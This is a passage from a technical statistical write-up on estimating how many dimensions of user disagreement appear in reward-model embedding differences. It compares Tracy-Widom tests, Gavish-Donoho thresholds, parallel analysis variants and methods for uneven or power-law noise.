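Collecting more choices from each person may help more than recruiting more people. If the error variance of a person's estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of choices they make, doubling that number doubles θ. Doubling the number of users lowers the threshold by only 29%.

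Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Kritchman and Nadler point out that projecting the data onto k directions chosen in advance lowers the threshold from √(d/n) to √(k/n). With 50 directions and 941 users, the threshold would be 0.23, and the θ = 3 spike would be detectable even if the projection preserved only 8% of its variance. Fifty random directions would preserve about 1%, which is too little. The top eigenvectors of E[zzᵀ] from pooled pairs are a reasonable candidate, and because that matrix doesn't depend on the choice labels, using it doesn't reveal how people differ. However, the test would miss any disagreement outside those 50 directions.

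### The Tracy-Widom test

The bulk edge is a limit for very large samples, and the largest noise eigenvalue varies around it. Johnstone showed that after centring and scaling, this eigenvalue follows the Tracy-Widom distribution. For real data, the distribution has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27, with 95% of it below 0.98 and 99% below 2.02.

To test the largest eigenvalue ℓ₁, an analyst first estimates the noise variance σ² and then computes a centre and a scale. Kritchman and Nadler use

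μ = (√(n − ½) + √(d − ½))² / n

s = ((√(n − ½) + √(d − ½)) / n) · (1/√(n − ½) + 1/√(d − ½))^(1/3).

The test statistic is t = (ℓ₁/σ² − μ)/s. If t is above 2.02, noise alone would produce an eigenvalue this large less than 1% of the time.

With 941 users and 4,096 dimensions, μ is 9.523 and s is 0.037, so the 99% threshold is 9.60, very close to the edge. For the spike with θ = 3, ℓ₁ is about 9.8 and t is about 7.6, a value that pure noise would exceed less than once in a million samples. The test correctly rejects noise, but the eigenvector is still 63 degrees from the true direction, so a tiny p-value is evidence of some structure and not of an accurate estimate of its direction.

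About 80% of the noise distribution lies below μ, so an analyst who used μ as the cut-off would report a spurious direction in roughly one in five samples of pure noise. Johnstone found the approximation useful even for small matrices. In 10,000 simulated 10-by-10 noise matrices, 95.4% of the largest eigenvalues fell below the nominal 95% point.

To count directions, the analyst applies the test repeatedly:

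1. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and start with k = 1.
2. Estimate the noise variance, treating the first k eigenvalues as possible signals and the rest as noise.
3. Compute μ and s with d − k in place of d, and compare ℓₖ with σ²(μ + cs), where c is the chosen Tracy-Widom percentile.
4. If ℓₖ is larger, count it, increase k by one and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and report k − 1.

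Johnstone proved that if r directions are real, the next sample eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest one from pure noise in d − r dimensions. This justifies the later steps, because comparing the eigenvalue with that noise distribution makes the test conservative. Kritchman and Nadler showed that, for a single signal above the detection threshold, the chance of counting too many signals approaches the chosen significance level as the data grow. They used a level of 0.5% in their simulations, and their software guide, *Rank Estimation in Linear Mixture Models* (2008), recommends 0.1%.

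Johnstone analysed 162 recordings of one speech sound by about 50 men, each recording reduced to 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest. The fourth was 3,447, above the 99% threshold of 1,768, and the same argument continued down to the twelfth. He concluded that the variances in the remaining directions were not equal, which is a weaker claim than saying the sound varies in twelve ways. Each man contributed about three recordings on average, so the recordings were not fully independent, and neighbouring frequencies in speech tend to rise and fall together. Either could raise eigenvalues above the threshold. Embeddings of many responses to the same prompts have the same problem.

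### Estimating the noise level

The test depends on σ², which the analyst rarely knows. The obvious estimate is the average of the d − k eigenvalues left after removing the signals. When γ is greater than 1, this average has to include the zero eigenvalues. With 941 users, leaving them out would inflate the estimate more than fourfold, and no realistic spike would pass the test.

Even when calculated properly, the average is a little too low. The sample eigenvalue of each spike contains some noise variance, and removing the spike removes that noise too. With k strong signals, the estimate is roughly 1 − k/n times the true value. The error is negligible with 550,000 pairs, but with 200 users and ten strong signals it lowers the estimate by 5% and the threshold by about 1.5. That drop is much larger than the Tracy-Widom scale s, which is 0.17 in this case, so noise eigenvalues would exceed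 the threshold.

Kritchman and Nadler correct this by estimating the noise and the signals together. For each signal, they solve the spike formula backwards to get from the sample eigenvalue ℓ to an estimate ρ of the true variance, using

ρ² − ρ(ℓ + σ² − σ²(d − k)/n) + ℓσ² = 0

and taking the larger solution. They return the difference ℓ − ρ to the noise total, recompute σ², and repeat until the numbers settle, usually within ten rounds. For ℓ = 9.8 and 941 users, with σ² = 1, this recovers a true variance of about 4. It is worth reporting ρ alongside ℓ in any case, since the raw eigenvalue makes this difference between people look more than twice as large as it is.

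In their simulations, the correction made a large difference when there were few observations. With two strong signals, 64 variables and 16 observations, the simple average led to the right count 61% of the time, and the corrected estimate 99% of the time. With 1,024 variables and 256 observations, the figures were 96% and 99%. When one of the two signals was only about 1.4 times the detection threshold, every method they tried did poorly in small samples, but their corrected test found both signals almost every time once there were 3,000 variables and 1,500 observations.

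All this assumes a single noise level to estimate. If the spectrum slopes down without a flat stretch, the answer depends on which eigenvalues the analyst takes to be noise. Ettori had a similar problem when using the bulk edge to shrink language models. The method keeps only the directions in a layer's activations whose eigenvalues are above the edge, then retrains the smaller model to imitate the larger one. It shrank BERT-base, an older language model, by about 81% with no loss of accuracy on average. But the result depended on the starting value for the noise variance, which Ettori took from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Values near the median worked best, and higher ones removed directions that the model needed. Ettori could choose the quantile by checking accuracy on a task, but someone counting preferences from a spectrum has no comparable check.

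### Why a detectable direction may not be worth keeping

Analysts often use another threshold, from *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013). It is designed for a different problem, which is to recover a signal matrix X from a data matrix Y, equal to X plus noise, with the smallest total squared error. For user data, each row of X would be a person's true deviation from the average preferences, and each row of Y a noisy estimate of it. A developer who wants more accurate weights for each user faces this problem.

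The method keeps some components of Y and sets the rest to zero. It works with singular values, which here are the square roots of n times the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. Let N be the larger of n and d, and β the smaller divided by the larger. The best cut-off is λ√N σ, where

λ = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square matrix, β is 1 and λ is 4/√3 (about 2.31), the number in the paper's title. Squaring the cut-off and dividing by n makes it comparable with eigenvalues.

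If σ is unknown, the rule replaces it with an estimate based on the median singular value, which a few spikes barely affect. For a square matrix, the cut-off becomes 2.858 times the median. For other shapes, the multiplier is approximately 0.56β³ − 0.95β² + 1.82β + 1.43.

The next table compares the thresholds on the eigenvalue scale, for d = 4,096 and σ² = 1.

| | 550,000 pairs | 941 users | 200 users |
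|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk edge | 1.180 | 9.53 | 30.5 |
| Tracy-Widom, 99% | 1.181 | 9.60 | 30.9 |
| Gavish-Donoho | 2.04 | 13.1 | 46.4 |
| θ needed to pass Gavish-Donoho | 1.03 | 7.2 | 24 |

The reconstruction threshold is much stricter than the other two, partly because noise remains along a spike even when its direction is well estimated. The pooled pairs provide enough data to estimate the direction of a spike with θ = 0.5 almost exactly, but each pair's position along it still contains noise with variance 1. Keeping the component adds that noise to the reconstruction, while dropping it loses a signal with a variance of only 0.5. Keeping it reduces reconstruction error only when θ is greater than about 1.

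In the user data, the component's direction is also wrong. For the earlier spike with θ = 3 and 941 users, dropping the component gives a squared error of 3 per user in estimated preferences, which is the variance of the missing signal. The Tracy-Widom test easily detects this spike, but keeping the component at full size more than triples the error, to about 9.7, because most of what it adds is noise in the wrong direction.

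Keeping the true number of components doesn't always give the best estimate of X. Gavish and Donoho compared their rule with one that knows the true rank of X and keeps exactly that many components. For square matrices, the worst-case error was 3 units per component with their rule and 5 with the one that uses the true rank. In *Deterministic parallel analysis*, Dobriban and Owen (2019) also observe that the best number of components for estimation can be much smaller than the true number.

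An analyst who wants to know whether people differ should therefore use a detection test, since the Gavish-Donoho rule would discard every real difference with θ between 2.1 and 7.2 in a study of 941 users. A developer who wants to adjust a reward model for each user can do better by scaling down each component's singular value than by keeping the component whole or dropping it. Gavish and Donoho note that the best such scaling rule has a worst-case error of 2 units per component. For the spike with θ = 3, the ideal scaling keeps about 16% of the singular value and lowers the error per user from 3 to about 2.8.

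## Running parallel analysis on embedding differences

The thresholds so far come from formulas that assume a single noise level. Parallel analysis gets its threshold from the data instead. The analyst scrambles the dataset to remove any structure its columns share, computes the eigenvalues of the scrambled version, and keeps only the components of the original data whose eigenvalues are larger than those.

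Psychologists developed parallel analysis for ability tests and questionnaires, where a "factor" is an unobserved trait that makes several answers rise and fall together. A common rule, due to Henry Kaiser, was to keep every factor whose eigenvalue in the correlation matrix is above one, the average. But noise alone puts some sample eigenvalues above one. *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) therefore compared the sample eigenvalues with those from a table of random numbers of the same size. Horn's first example, as John McArdle recounts in Psychometrika, had 297 people and 65 measures of ability. Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9.

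Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis still give different results on recent data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses AI models' scores on six benchmarks, where the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would have kept it, but parallel analysis rejected it because the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in 10,000 scrambled versions of the scores was 1.92.

### The procedure

Horn simulated his comparison data. In 1992, Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu proposed shuffling the real data instead, and theirs is now the more common version. For difference vectors, the steps are:

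1. Put the n difference vectors in the rows of a table with d columns, one for each embedding coordinate. Make each column average zero.
2. Compute the sample eigenvalues ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix.
3. Create a null dataset. In Horn's version, fill each column with independent normal random numbers that have the same variance as the real column. In Buja and Eyuboglu's version, shuffle the values within each column, using a new random order for every column.
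4. Compute the eigenvalues of the null dataset. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 19 times.
5. For each k, set a cut-off cₖ from the null values of the k-th eigenvalue. Horn used their mean, while many later users take the 95th percentile.
6. Start with k = 1. If ℓₖ is above cₖ, count the component and go on to the next. Stop at the first one that fails, even if a later one would pass, and report k − 1.

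The mean is a lenient cut-off, because in pure noise ℓ₁ exceeds it nearly half the time. Dobriban and Owen describe a standard version that uses 19 shuffles and requires ℓ₁ to exceed all 19 null values. If the data are only noise, ℓ₁ is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so it comes first 5% of the time. In large datasets, the stricter rule raises the cut-off only slightly. With 2,000 observations of 200 coordinates, the 95th percentile of the top null eigenvalue is less than 2% above its mean.

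Hong and colleagues also consider comparing every ℓₖ with the largest null eigenvalue rather than the k-th. This takes less computation and never keeps more components than the k-th comparison does, but it misses more of the weak ones.

Shuffling a column in step 1 doesn't change its average, so if the average difference vector μ stayed in the data, it would raise the null eigenvalues as well as the real ones. Subtracting μ solves this but discards the label information. Another option is to first reverse the sign of each whole difference vector at random, which leaves E[zzᵀ] unchanged and brings the column averages close to zero. Shuffling can then destroy μ like any other structure.

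The scrambling method determines what counts as noise. The third option in this table is more recent and is meant for data in which some entries are noisier than others.

| Scrambling | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating normal numbers | Each column's variance | Links between columns, and outliers |
| Shuffling each column | Every value in each column, including outliers | Links between columns, and which row each value came from |
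| Giving every entry a random sign | The size of every entry, in its original place | Links between columns, and column averages |

### When shuffling gives the right count

Parallel analysis had almost no theory behind it until Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, worked out when shuffling succeeds. Suppose the data are signal plus noise, the rows are independent, and the noise is independent across columns. Shuffling then leaves the noise statistically unchanged, but it breaks up a factor because values that rose and fell together are now in different rows. If what remains of the factor is small enough, the null eigenvalues are those of the noise alone.

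Dobriban proved that, under certain conditions, as n and d grow, parallel analysis keeps every component whose singular value is above the largest noise singular value by a fixed margin, and drops every component whose singular value is below it by a fixed margin. With isotropic noise, this cut-off corresponds to the detection threshold θ > √γ. The theorem doesn't cover components close to the noise level.

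One of the conditions is that each factor affects many columns. If a factor affects only one column, shuffling reorders that column's values without changing their variance, so the null data have as much variance in that column as the real data. This condition is fairly mild in practice. In simulations with 300 columns, Dobriban found that a factor spread over six was enough.

The theorem also requires d to grow at least as fast as n and the factors not to be too strong. These conditions are related because shuffling turns a factor into noise without removing its variance. With only three columns, each holds about a third of that variance, which raises the null eigenvalues a lot, but with thousands of columns, each holds very little unless the factor is huge.

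### How a strong factor hides a weak one

In an example with 2,000 observations of 200 coordinates and a noise variance of 1, γ = 0.1, so the bulk edge is (1 + √0.1)² = 1.73 and the detection threshold for θ is 0.32. The data contain two perpendicular factors, each spread evenly over all 200 coordinates. The strong one has θ = 324 and the weak one has θ = 2, about six times the threshold. The weak factor's sample eigenvalue is close to 3 × 1.05 = 3.15, well above the bulk edge of 1.73.

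The strong factor adds 324/200 = 1.62 to the variance of every column. After shuffling, this variance is indistinguishable from noise, so the noise variance appears to be about 2.6, and the null edge rises in proportion, from 1.73 to about 4.5. Parallel analysis keeps the strong factor but rejects the second, because the second eigenvalue, 3.15, is below that edge. In this dataset, it would miss any second factor with θ below about 3.4, which is more than ten times the detection threshold.

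In general, if evenly spread factors have a total excess variance of Θ, the null edge is about (1 + Θ/d)(1 + √γ)² times the true noise variance. Dobriban calls this effect shadowing. He simulated it with 500 observations of 300 variables and two factors, each easy to detect alone. Parallel analysis began to miss the weaker factor when the stronger one's loadings (the amounts by which it moves each variable) were about four times as large, and consistently missed it at about six times. The loadings were random, so the strong factor added far more variance to some columns than to others, which raises the null edge more than the even spread in the example above.

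Response length or language could easily account for most of the variance in the difference vectors. If so, it will raise the null eigenvalues for the other directions, and parallel analysis may stop before it reaches any weaker direction that matters to people.

### Removing the strong factor first

Dobriban and Owen developed a way to deal with shadowing in stages. They first replaced the shuffling with a calculation, which they call deterministic parallel analysis (DPA). Since shuffling preserves each column's variance and destroys the links between columns, random matrix theory can predict the top null eigenvalue from the column variances Φ₁, …, Φ_d alone. It is the smallest value of

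z(v) = −1/v + (γ/d) Σⱼ Φⱼ / (1 + Φⱼv)

for v between −1/max(Φⱼ) and 0. When every Φⱼ is 1, the minimum is the familiar (1 + √γ)². DPA gives the same answer every time and was 10 to 15 times faster than 20 shuffles. Because it uses the edge itself as the cut-off, it will sometimes find a component in pure noise. Dobriban and Owen suggest requiring singular values to be 5% above the edge when this matters.

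DPA is still prone to shadowing because the column variances include the strong factor. The next version, deflated DPA (DDPA), subtracts each component from the data as soon as it passes, then recomputes the column variances and the edge. In the worked example, subtracting the strong factor lowers the column variances from about 2.6 to about 1. The edge falls back to roughly 1.75, and the weak factor passes easily.

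In simulations with two or three factors, DDPA found about the right number regardless of how strong the largest factor was. Its count varied more between datasets than DPA's because the directions it subtracts are estimates. Each subtraction also lowers the threshold for the next component, so accepting one component can lead to accepting several more.

Dobriban and Owen applied all three methods to genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 markers per person. Shuffling kept 212 components, DPA kept 122, and DDPA kept 1,042, the most that data from 1,043 people can have. They attribute this to clustering, since the people came from 51 populations within a few continents and were not independent draws from one distribution. Responses to the same prompts cluster in a similar way, so DDPA could well fail on embeddings too.

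A stricter version, DDPA+, kept four components in the genetic data. It keeps a component only if including it brings the estimated signal closer to the true signal, which is the Gavish-Donoho criterion extended to columns with unequal noise. The condition is σ < 2sab, where s is the singular value of the true component, σ is that of the sample component, and a and b are the cosines between the true and estimated singular vectors on each side. The weak factor in the worked example meets this condition, since σ is 1.77 and 2sab is about 2.2. But plots of the genetic data showed clusters along at least the first eight components, so DDPA+ probably stopped too early if the goal is to count the real components.

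The null data can also include the strong factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which measures how well language models play strategic games, does this with the scores of 12 models on 50 games. The first factor explained 38% of the variance, above the 95th percentile of 33% for null data with no common factor. To test the second factor, the paper used null data with exactly one factor plus estimation noise. The second factor explained 16%, below this null's 95th percentile of 18%, so it did not pass. This approach needs good estimates of the first factor and the noise, but it addresses the right question, whether one factor is enough.

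### Unequal noise

Shuffling also goes wrong when some rows are noisier than others, because it mixes their values and evens out the variance across rows. Hong and colleagues give an example with 500 rows and 800 columns of pure noise, where the variance is 0.1 in half the rows and 0.9 in the rest. Estimates of people's preference vectors could have this pattern if half the people made nine times as many choices as the others.

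After shuffling, every entry has an average variance of 0.5, which puts the null edge at about 2.6. But in the real data, the noisier 250 rows alone produce an eigenvalue of about 3.5. Parallel analysis would therefore find many components where there are none, and an analyst might report them as differences between people.

Hong and colleagues instead flip the sign of each entry at random. An entry of 0.3 either stays 0.3 or becomes −0.3, but it doesn't move, so noisy rows remain noisy. If the noise entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this controls false positives at any sample size. With 19 sets of random signs, for instance, requiring ℓ₁ to exceed all 19 null values limits the chance of finding a component in pure noise to at most 5%. To count factors correctly in large datasets, the method again needs each factor to be spread over many rows and columns.

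In tests on data with one real component, sign flips gave the right count in nearly every run, while shuffling found more spurious components as the noise became more unequal. On 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths, shuffling kept 133 components and sign flips kept 4 when the k-th eigenvalue was compared with the k-th null value. When every eigenvalue was compared with the largest null value, shuffling kept 1 and sign flips kept 2. Shuffling probably dropped to 1 because the strongest component hid the others, a problem called shadowing that can also affect sign flips.

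For noise that is correlated within known blocks of entries, Hong and colleagues flip all the signs in a block together. In their simulations, this was the only method that still gave the right count as the correlation grew. It doesn't transfer well to embeddings, because noise in any coordinate may be correlated with noise in all the others. A block would then have to include whole rows, each of which is a difference vector, and flipping the sign of a whole row doesn't change the spectrum.

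### Ranks instead of values

Outliers also cause problems for parallel analysis. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) proposes Rank PA, which replaces each value with its rank within its column, from 1 to n, and then runs parallel analysis on the ranks. The largest value in a column becomes n no matter how extreme it was. Rank PA assumes that the data are continuous and that the noise columns are independent.

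Jha tested Rank PA with 2,000 observations, 200 variables and 12 equally strong factors, using noise with many more outliers than a normal distribution. When the factors were weak, Rank PA found the right number every time, while ordinary parallel analysis did so in 10% to 15% of runs. With 48 factors, Rank PA was right at most 10% of the time. With stronger factors, the two methods did about equally well.

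Jha also argues that ranks should reduce shadowing, since they don't depend on how strong a signal is. The simulations partly support this. In runs with 400 variables, normal noise and a mixture of strong and weak factors, Rank PA found the right number of factors at least 99% of the time when there were 12, while ordinary parallel analysis never did. But when there were 24, Rank PA was always right under one of Jha's two designs and never under the other, where DPA was right in 79% of runs.

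Rank PA would still miss the weak factor in the worked example. Ranking gives every column the same variance, but the strong factor still accounts for 62% of it. For normally distributed data, correlations between ranks are nearly the same as those between the original values, so the weak factor's eigenvalue would be about 3.15/2.62 = 1.2, below the null edge of 1.73. Rank PA probably helps most when a strong factor gives a few columns much more variance than the rest. In that case, standardising the columns should provide much of the same benefit. Adjusted correlation thresholding, which uses ordinary correlations, was also right every time under one of Jha's two designs with mixed factors and normal noise. Under the other, it was right about half the time with 12 factors and never with 24.

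Jha's consistency theorem for Rank PA sets no minimum strength for the factors. It needs one, because a factor below the detection threshold doesn't separate from the noise, whether the analyst uses values or ranks. In Jha's simulations, sign flips had very low accuracy even with equally strong factors and normal noise, where shuffling was nearly perfect. Sign flips and shuffling should behave almost identically on data like that, so the low accuracy may be due to how Jha implemented the sign flips.

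### The count depends on the axes

All these methods compare the real data with null data whose columns are unrelated to each other. The columns depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change the spectrum of the real data, but it can change the spectrum of the null data, and therefore the number of components counted as signal.

Repeating the four difference vectors from the first section, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), over thousands of pairs gives eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and a variance of 5 in both columns. Shuffling each column separately removes the correlation between them, so both null eigenvalues are close to 5. The first component passes because its eigenvalue of 9 exceeds the first null eigenvalue.

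If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees to lie along the eigenvectors, the columns have variances of 9 and 1. Shuffling doesn't change a column's variance, so the null data also have a variance of 9 along the first axis, and their top eigenvalue is at least 9. The first component therefore fails, and the count for the same data is now zero.

The same thing happens with any dataset. The top eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the largest variance in any direction, so it can't be smaller than the variance of any column. If the axes are the data's own principal components, the largest column variance is ℓ₁. Every shuffle therefore gives a top null eigenvalue of at least ℓ₁, and parallel analysis retains no components.

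The other versions have the same problem. Random signs also preserve column variances, apart from any change in the averages. The edge that DPA calculates is always above the largest column variance, so nothing passes the first test and deflation never starts. Ranks give every column the same variance, but the columns are already uncorrelated on these axes, so Rank PA has little to detect.

In a questionnaire, the axes are a natural choice because each column is a question, and it makes sense to ask whether the answers to different questions are related. The coordinates of an embedding have no such agreed meaning. If we rotate every embedding φ and the weight vector w in the same way, every score w·φ stays the same, so we can't use the scores to choose one set of axes over another.

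The problem is greatest for pooled pairs. With 550,000 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, sampling noise has little effect, so the null eigenvalues are close to the column variances in descending order. Parallel analysis then mostly compares the variances along the principal components with the variances along the embedding's arbitrary coordinate axes.

Suppose the k-th eigenvalue of such an embedding is proportional to 1/k, so the spectrum declines smoothly with no break between signal and noise. Parallel analysis retains no components on the principal axes and about 400 on axes chosen so that all the columns have equal variance, and neither count has anything to do with preferences. The cutoff near 400 is roughly where the spectrum falls below 1.1 to 1.2 times its average, so with this many pairs parallel analysis is hardly different from Kaiser's rule.

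An analyst who uses parallel analysis on embeddings should repeat it after several random rotations and report how the number of factors it finds changes. A random rotation spreads each factor over many columns, as Dobriban's theorem requires, and makes the column variances more equal. The test then approximates a comparison with isotropic noise, which is a clear null hypothesis, although real embeddings will almost certainly violate it.

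Comparing embeddings with random vectors is also a very easy test to pass. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) use embeddings to study the structure of psychological questionnaires before anyone has answered them. They embedded 50 personality items as vectors of length 4,096 and analysed the similarities between items. For 50 random vectors of that length, the null edge would be (1 + √(50/4,096))² = 1.23. But even items about different traits had an average cosine similarity of 0.57. If all the pairs were that similar, the largest eigenvalue would be about 29. Almost any 50 English sentences might pass such a test, so embeddings of real but unrelated sentences would be a more useful comparison. Taking differences between responses removes the similarity that all embeddings share, but not structure from other sources, such as length or language.

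Parallel analysis is better suited to the users-by-pairs choice matrix, where each column is a pair of responses that users judged. Shuffling a column preserves how many users chose each response but breaks any link with their other choices, as we would expect if users had no consistent differences in taste. When users judge different pairs, the shuffling must also keep each user's set of pairs fixed.

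## Correcting for correlated embeddings and reused responses

Most of the thresholds so far assume that noise has the same variance in every direction and that each row is an independent observation. Embeddings violate the first assumption because their coordinates are correlated and have very different variances. Preference datasets often violate the second because people compare several responses to the same prompt. Both problems push noise eigenvalues above the isotropic edge, so an analyst who ignores them will usually count too many directions as signal.

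### What embedding spectra look like

Language-model embeddings tend to have a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long, smooth decline. Researchers usually describe the decline as a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α). Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found this pattern in the last layer's vector for the last token of a text, which is the vector most reward heads use.

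The exponent α is often close to 1. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) reports fitted values of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.99 for three language models, measured on last-layer vectors that were grouped by next token and averaged within each group. If α is 1 and the embedding has 4,096 dimensions, the first direction holds 11% of the variance, the first ten hold 33%, and it takes nearly 1,700 to reach 90%.

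*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the eigenvalues of the embedding covariance follow a power law because word frequencies do. Suppose the k-th most common token has frequency pₖ, and different tokens have nearly perpendicular embeddings vₖ of length 1. The covariance is then Σ pₖvₖvₖᵀ, and its eigenvalues are close to the frequencies pₖ. This argument covers the embeddings that go into a model, and the spectra of later layers may have their shape for other reasons.

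A single power law describes a spectrum only roughly. The fitted slope depends on the range of ranks used, according to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which studies image networks. Its fits start at rank 11 because the leading eigenvalues of trained networks reflect the averages of the ten image classes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), a single power law was the best of five descriptions in under 7% of cases, though that result concerns an information metric, not an embedding covariance. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, measured 25 models and found that the quality of the fit varied between layers. The quality of the fit predicted a layer's usefulness for other tasks better than the exponent did, and layers with poorer fits tended to be more useful.

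Preference training also changes the spectrum. Li and colleagues found that it flattened when developers trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation, which uses the same kind of paired choices as a reward model. Training a reward model may have a similar effect, but none of these studies measured a reward model's difference vectors. An analyst should therefore measure the spectrum of those vectors before assuming an exponent.

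### Why a smooth decline has no natural cut-off

The spiked model requires the noise eigenvalues to form a flat stretch, which a power-law spectrum doesn't have. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, for example, no rank marks the end of the signal. *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix* (Ke, Ma and Lin, 2020) notes that the gaps between eigenvalues in many real datasets vary slowly, "without a clear cut".

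The count then depends on which eigenvalues the analyst uses to estimate the noise variance. For 550,000 independent pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the isotropic edge is 1.18 times the noise variance. The table applies that edge to a 1/k spectrum, using four estimates of the noise variance.

| Source of the noise variance | Directions above the edge |
|---|---|
| Average of all eigenvalues | About 390 |
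| Average of the middle 60% | About 1,500 |
| Median eigenvalue | About 1,740 |
| Average of the eigenvalues not yet counted, updated at each step | About 3,700 |

With isotropic noise and a few spikes, these estimates would nearly agree. The last row is the repeated Tracy-Widom test described earlier. It accepts so many directions because each one it accepts lowers the average of the remaining eigenvalues, which makes the next direction more likely to pass.

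Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every eigenvalue beyond some rank r as white noise. White noise would make these eigenvalues equal, but their proof shows only that they all approach zero as the dimension grows. With α = 1.2 and 4,096 dimensions, the 101st eigenvalue is 85 times the last one. An analyst who used the average of that tail as the noise level would mistake many of its eigenvalues for signals.

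Effective rank needs no threshold. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of variance along direction i. It equals m when m directions share all the variance equally, and it is about 430 for the 1/k spectrum. Li and colleagues reasonably use it to track how evenly a model spreads its variance. But it doesn't estimate how many directions carry signal, because pure noise also has a high effective rank.

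### Thresholds for uneven noise

The Marchenko-Pastur law generalises to noise with any covariance. The bulk then depends on all the eigenvalues of the noise covariance, and the formula from deterministic parallel analysis gives its upper edge when these eigenvalues replace the column variances. *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves precise versions of the law for data whose coordinates depend on one another in more complicated ways than correlation.

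This law requires the noise covariance, and estimating it from the same data can be circular. Seddik compared the spectrum of GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings, which have 768 dimensions, with the generalised law. The bulk matched closely, and roughly 10 to 30 eigenvalues lay outside it. But the noise covariance was estimated from the same embeddings. Because there are 65 times as many tokens as dimensions, sampling changes the eigenvalues very little, and the generalised law would closely reproduce almost any spectrum used as its input. The match is therefore weak evidence that the bulk is noise. The 10 to 30 outliers stand apart in the plot, but their exact number depends on how many of the largest eigenvalues the analyst leaves out of the noise covariance.

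Several methods replace the unknown noise covariance with an assumption.

**Bulk eigenvalue matching.** Ke and colleagues fit the noise model to the middle of the spectrum, where a few spikes have almost no influence. In the simplest version, the steps are:

1. Take the middle 60% of the nonzero eigenvalues.
2. For each eigenvalue ℓₖ, find the value qₖ that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts at that rank when the noise variance is 1.
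3. Fit a line through the origin, ℓₖ ≈ σ²qₖ. Its slope is Σqₖℓₖ / Σqₖ².
4. Count the eigenvalues above the Tracy-Widom threshold for that value of σ².

In a simulation with 1,000 observations of 500 variables, ten spikes and a true noise variance of 2, the fitted slope was 2.04. The full version lets the noise variance vary across coordinates according to a gamma distribution, and finds the threshold by simulation. Although its model describes the noise covariance as diagonal, the calculation uses only the eigenvalues, so rotating the embedding doesn't change the count, unlike in parallel analysis.

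On the 1/k spectrum, the simple version gives about 1,500 directions and the full version, by a rough calculation, about 170. Ke and colleagues recommend checking the model by plotting the fitted curve over the middle eigenvalues. The best gamma curve for this spectrum is about 30% too low at one end of the fitted range, so an analyst who followed their advice would reject the model and report neither number.

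**ScreeNOT.** Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, extend the reconstruction threshold of Gavish and Donoho to correlated noise. The analyst gives an upper limit on the number of signals. The algorithm removes that many of the largest singular values, fills the gap using the ones just below, and treats the result as the noise singular values s. Let D(y) be the product of two averages of y/(y² − s²), one over the rows and one over the columns, with s = 0 wherever there are no singular values left. The threshold is the value of y where

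y·D′(y)/D(y) = −4.

At that point, keeping a component and dropping it give the same squared error. In large samples, the rule typically picks the best threshold for the given dataset. It allows correlation between rows, between columns or both, but assumes that the noise singular values stay within a fixed range as the data grow. A 1/k spectrum breaks this assumption if all of it is noise, because its largest eigenvalue grows from 460 times the average with 4,096 dimensions to about 850 times with 8,192.

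Fan, Guo and Zheng proposed **adjusted correlation thresholding** in 2020. They standardise the coordinates, correct the largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for their upward bias, and count those above 1 + √(d/n). They assume that the factors account for all the correlation between coordinates. With 550,000 pairs the cut-off is 1.09, so the method is close to Kaiser's rule. It would count about 420 directions in a 1/k spectrum whose coordinates have equal variance. Jha argues that it also fails when the noise has heavy tails or when strong and weak factors occur together.

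Biwhitening rescales the rows and columns of a table until the noise variance averages 1 in every row and column, after which the ordinary bulk edge applies. Boris Landa and co-authors designed it for tables of counts, such as the activity of each gene in each cell. The noise must be independent between entries, and the analyst must be able to estimate its variance from the data. This is easy for Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. Embeddings have no such rule, and their entries aren't independent.

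**Eigenvalue ratios.** These methods look for an unusually large drop in the spectrum. Alexei Onatski's version compares successive gaps, using the largest value of

(ℓₖ − ℓₖ₊₁) / (ℓₖ₊₁ − ℓₖ₊₂).

For a 1/k spectrum, this ratio is (k + 2)/k, which is 3 for the first direction, 2 for the second, and smaller for each one after that. An analyst who picked the largest ratio would therefore always report one direction, while the other methods give hundreds or thousands.

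| Method | Main assumption | Does rotating the axes matter? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Marchenko-Pastur edge | Known noise covariance | No | Data with repeated measurements |
| Bulk eigenvalue matching | Few spikes, and noise variances that follow a gamma distribution | No | Detection, if the curve fits the middle of the spectrum |
| ScreeNOT | Noise singular values within a fixed range | No | Reconstructing people's preferences from noisy estimates |
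| Adjusted correlation thresholding | No correlation left after removing the factors | Yes | Questionnaires and other data with meaningful columns |
| Biwhitening | Independent entries with variances that the data reveal | Yes | Tables of counts |
| Eigenvalue ratios | A clear gap after the last signal | No | A quick check for a few dominant factors |

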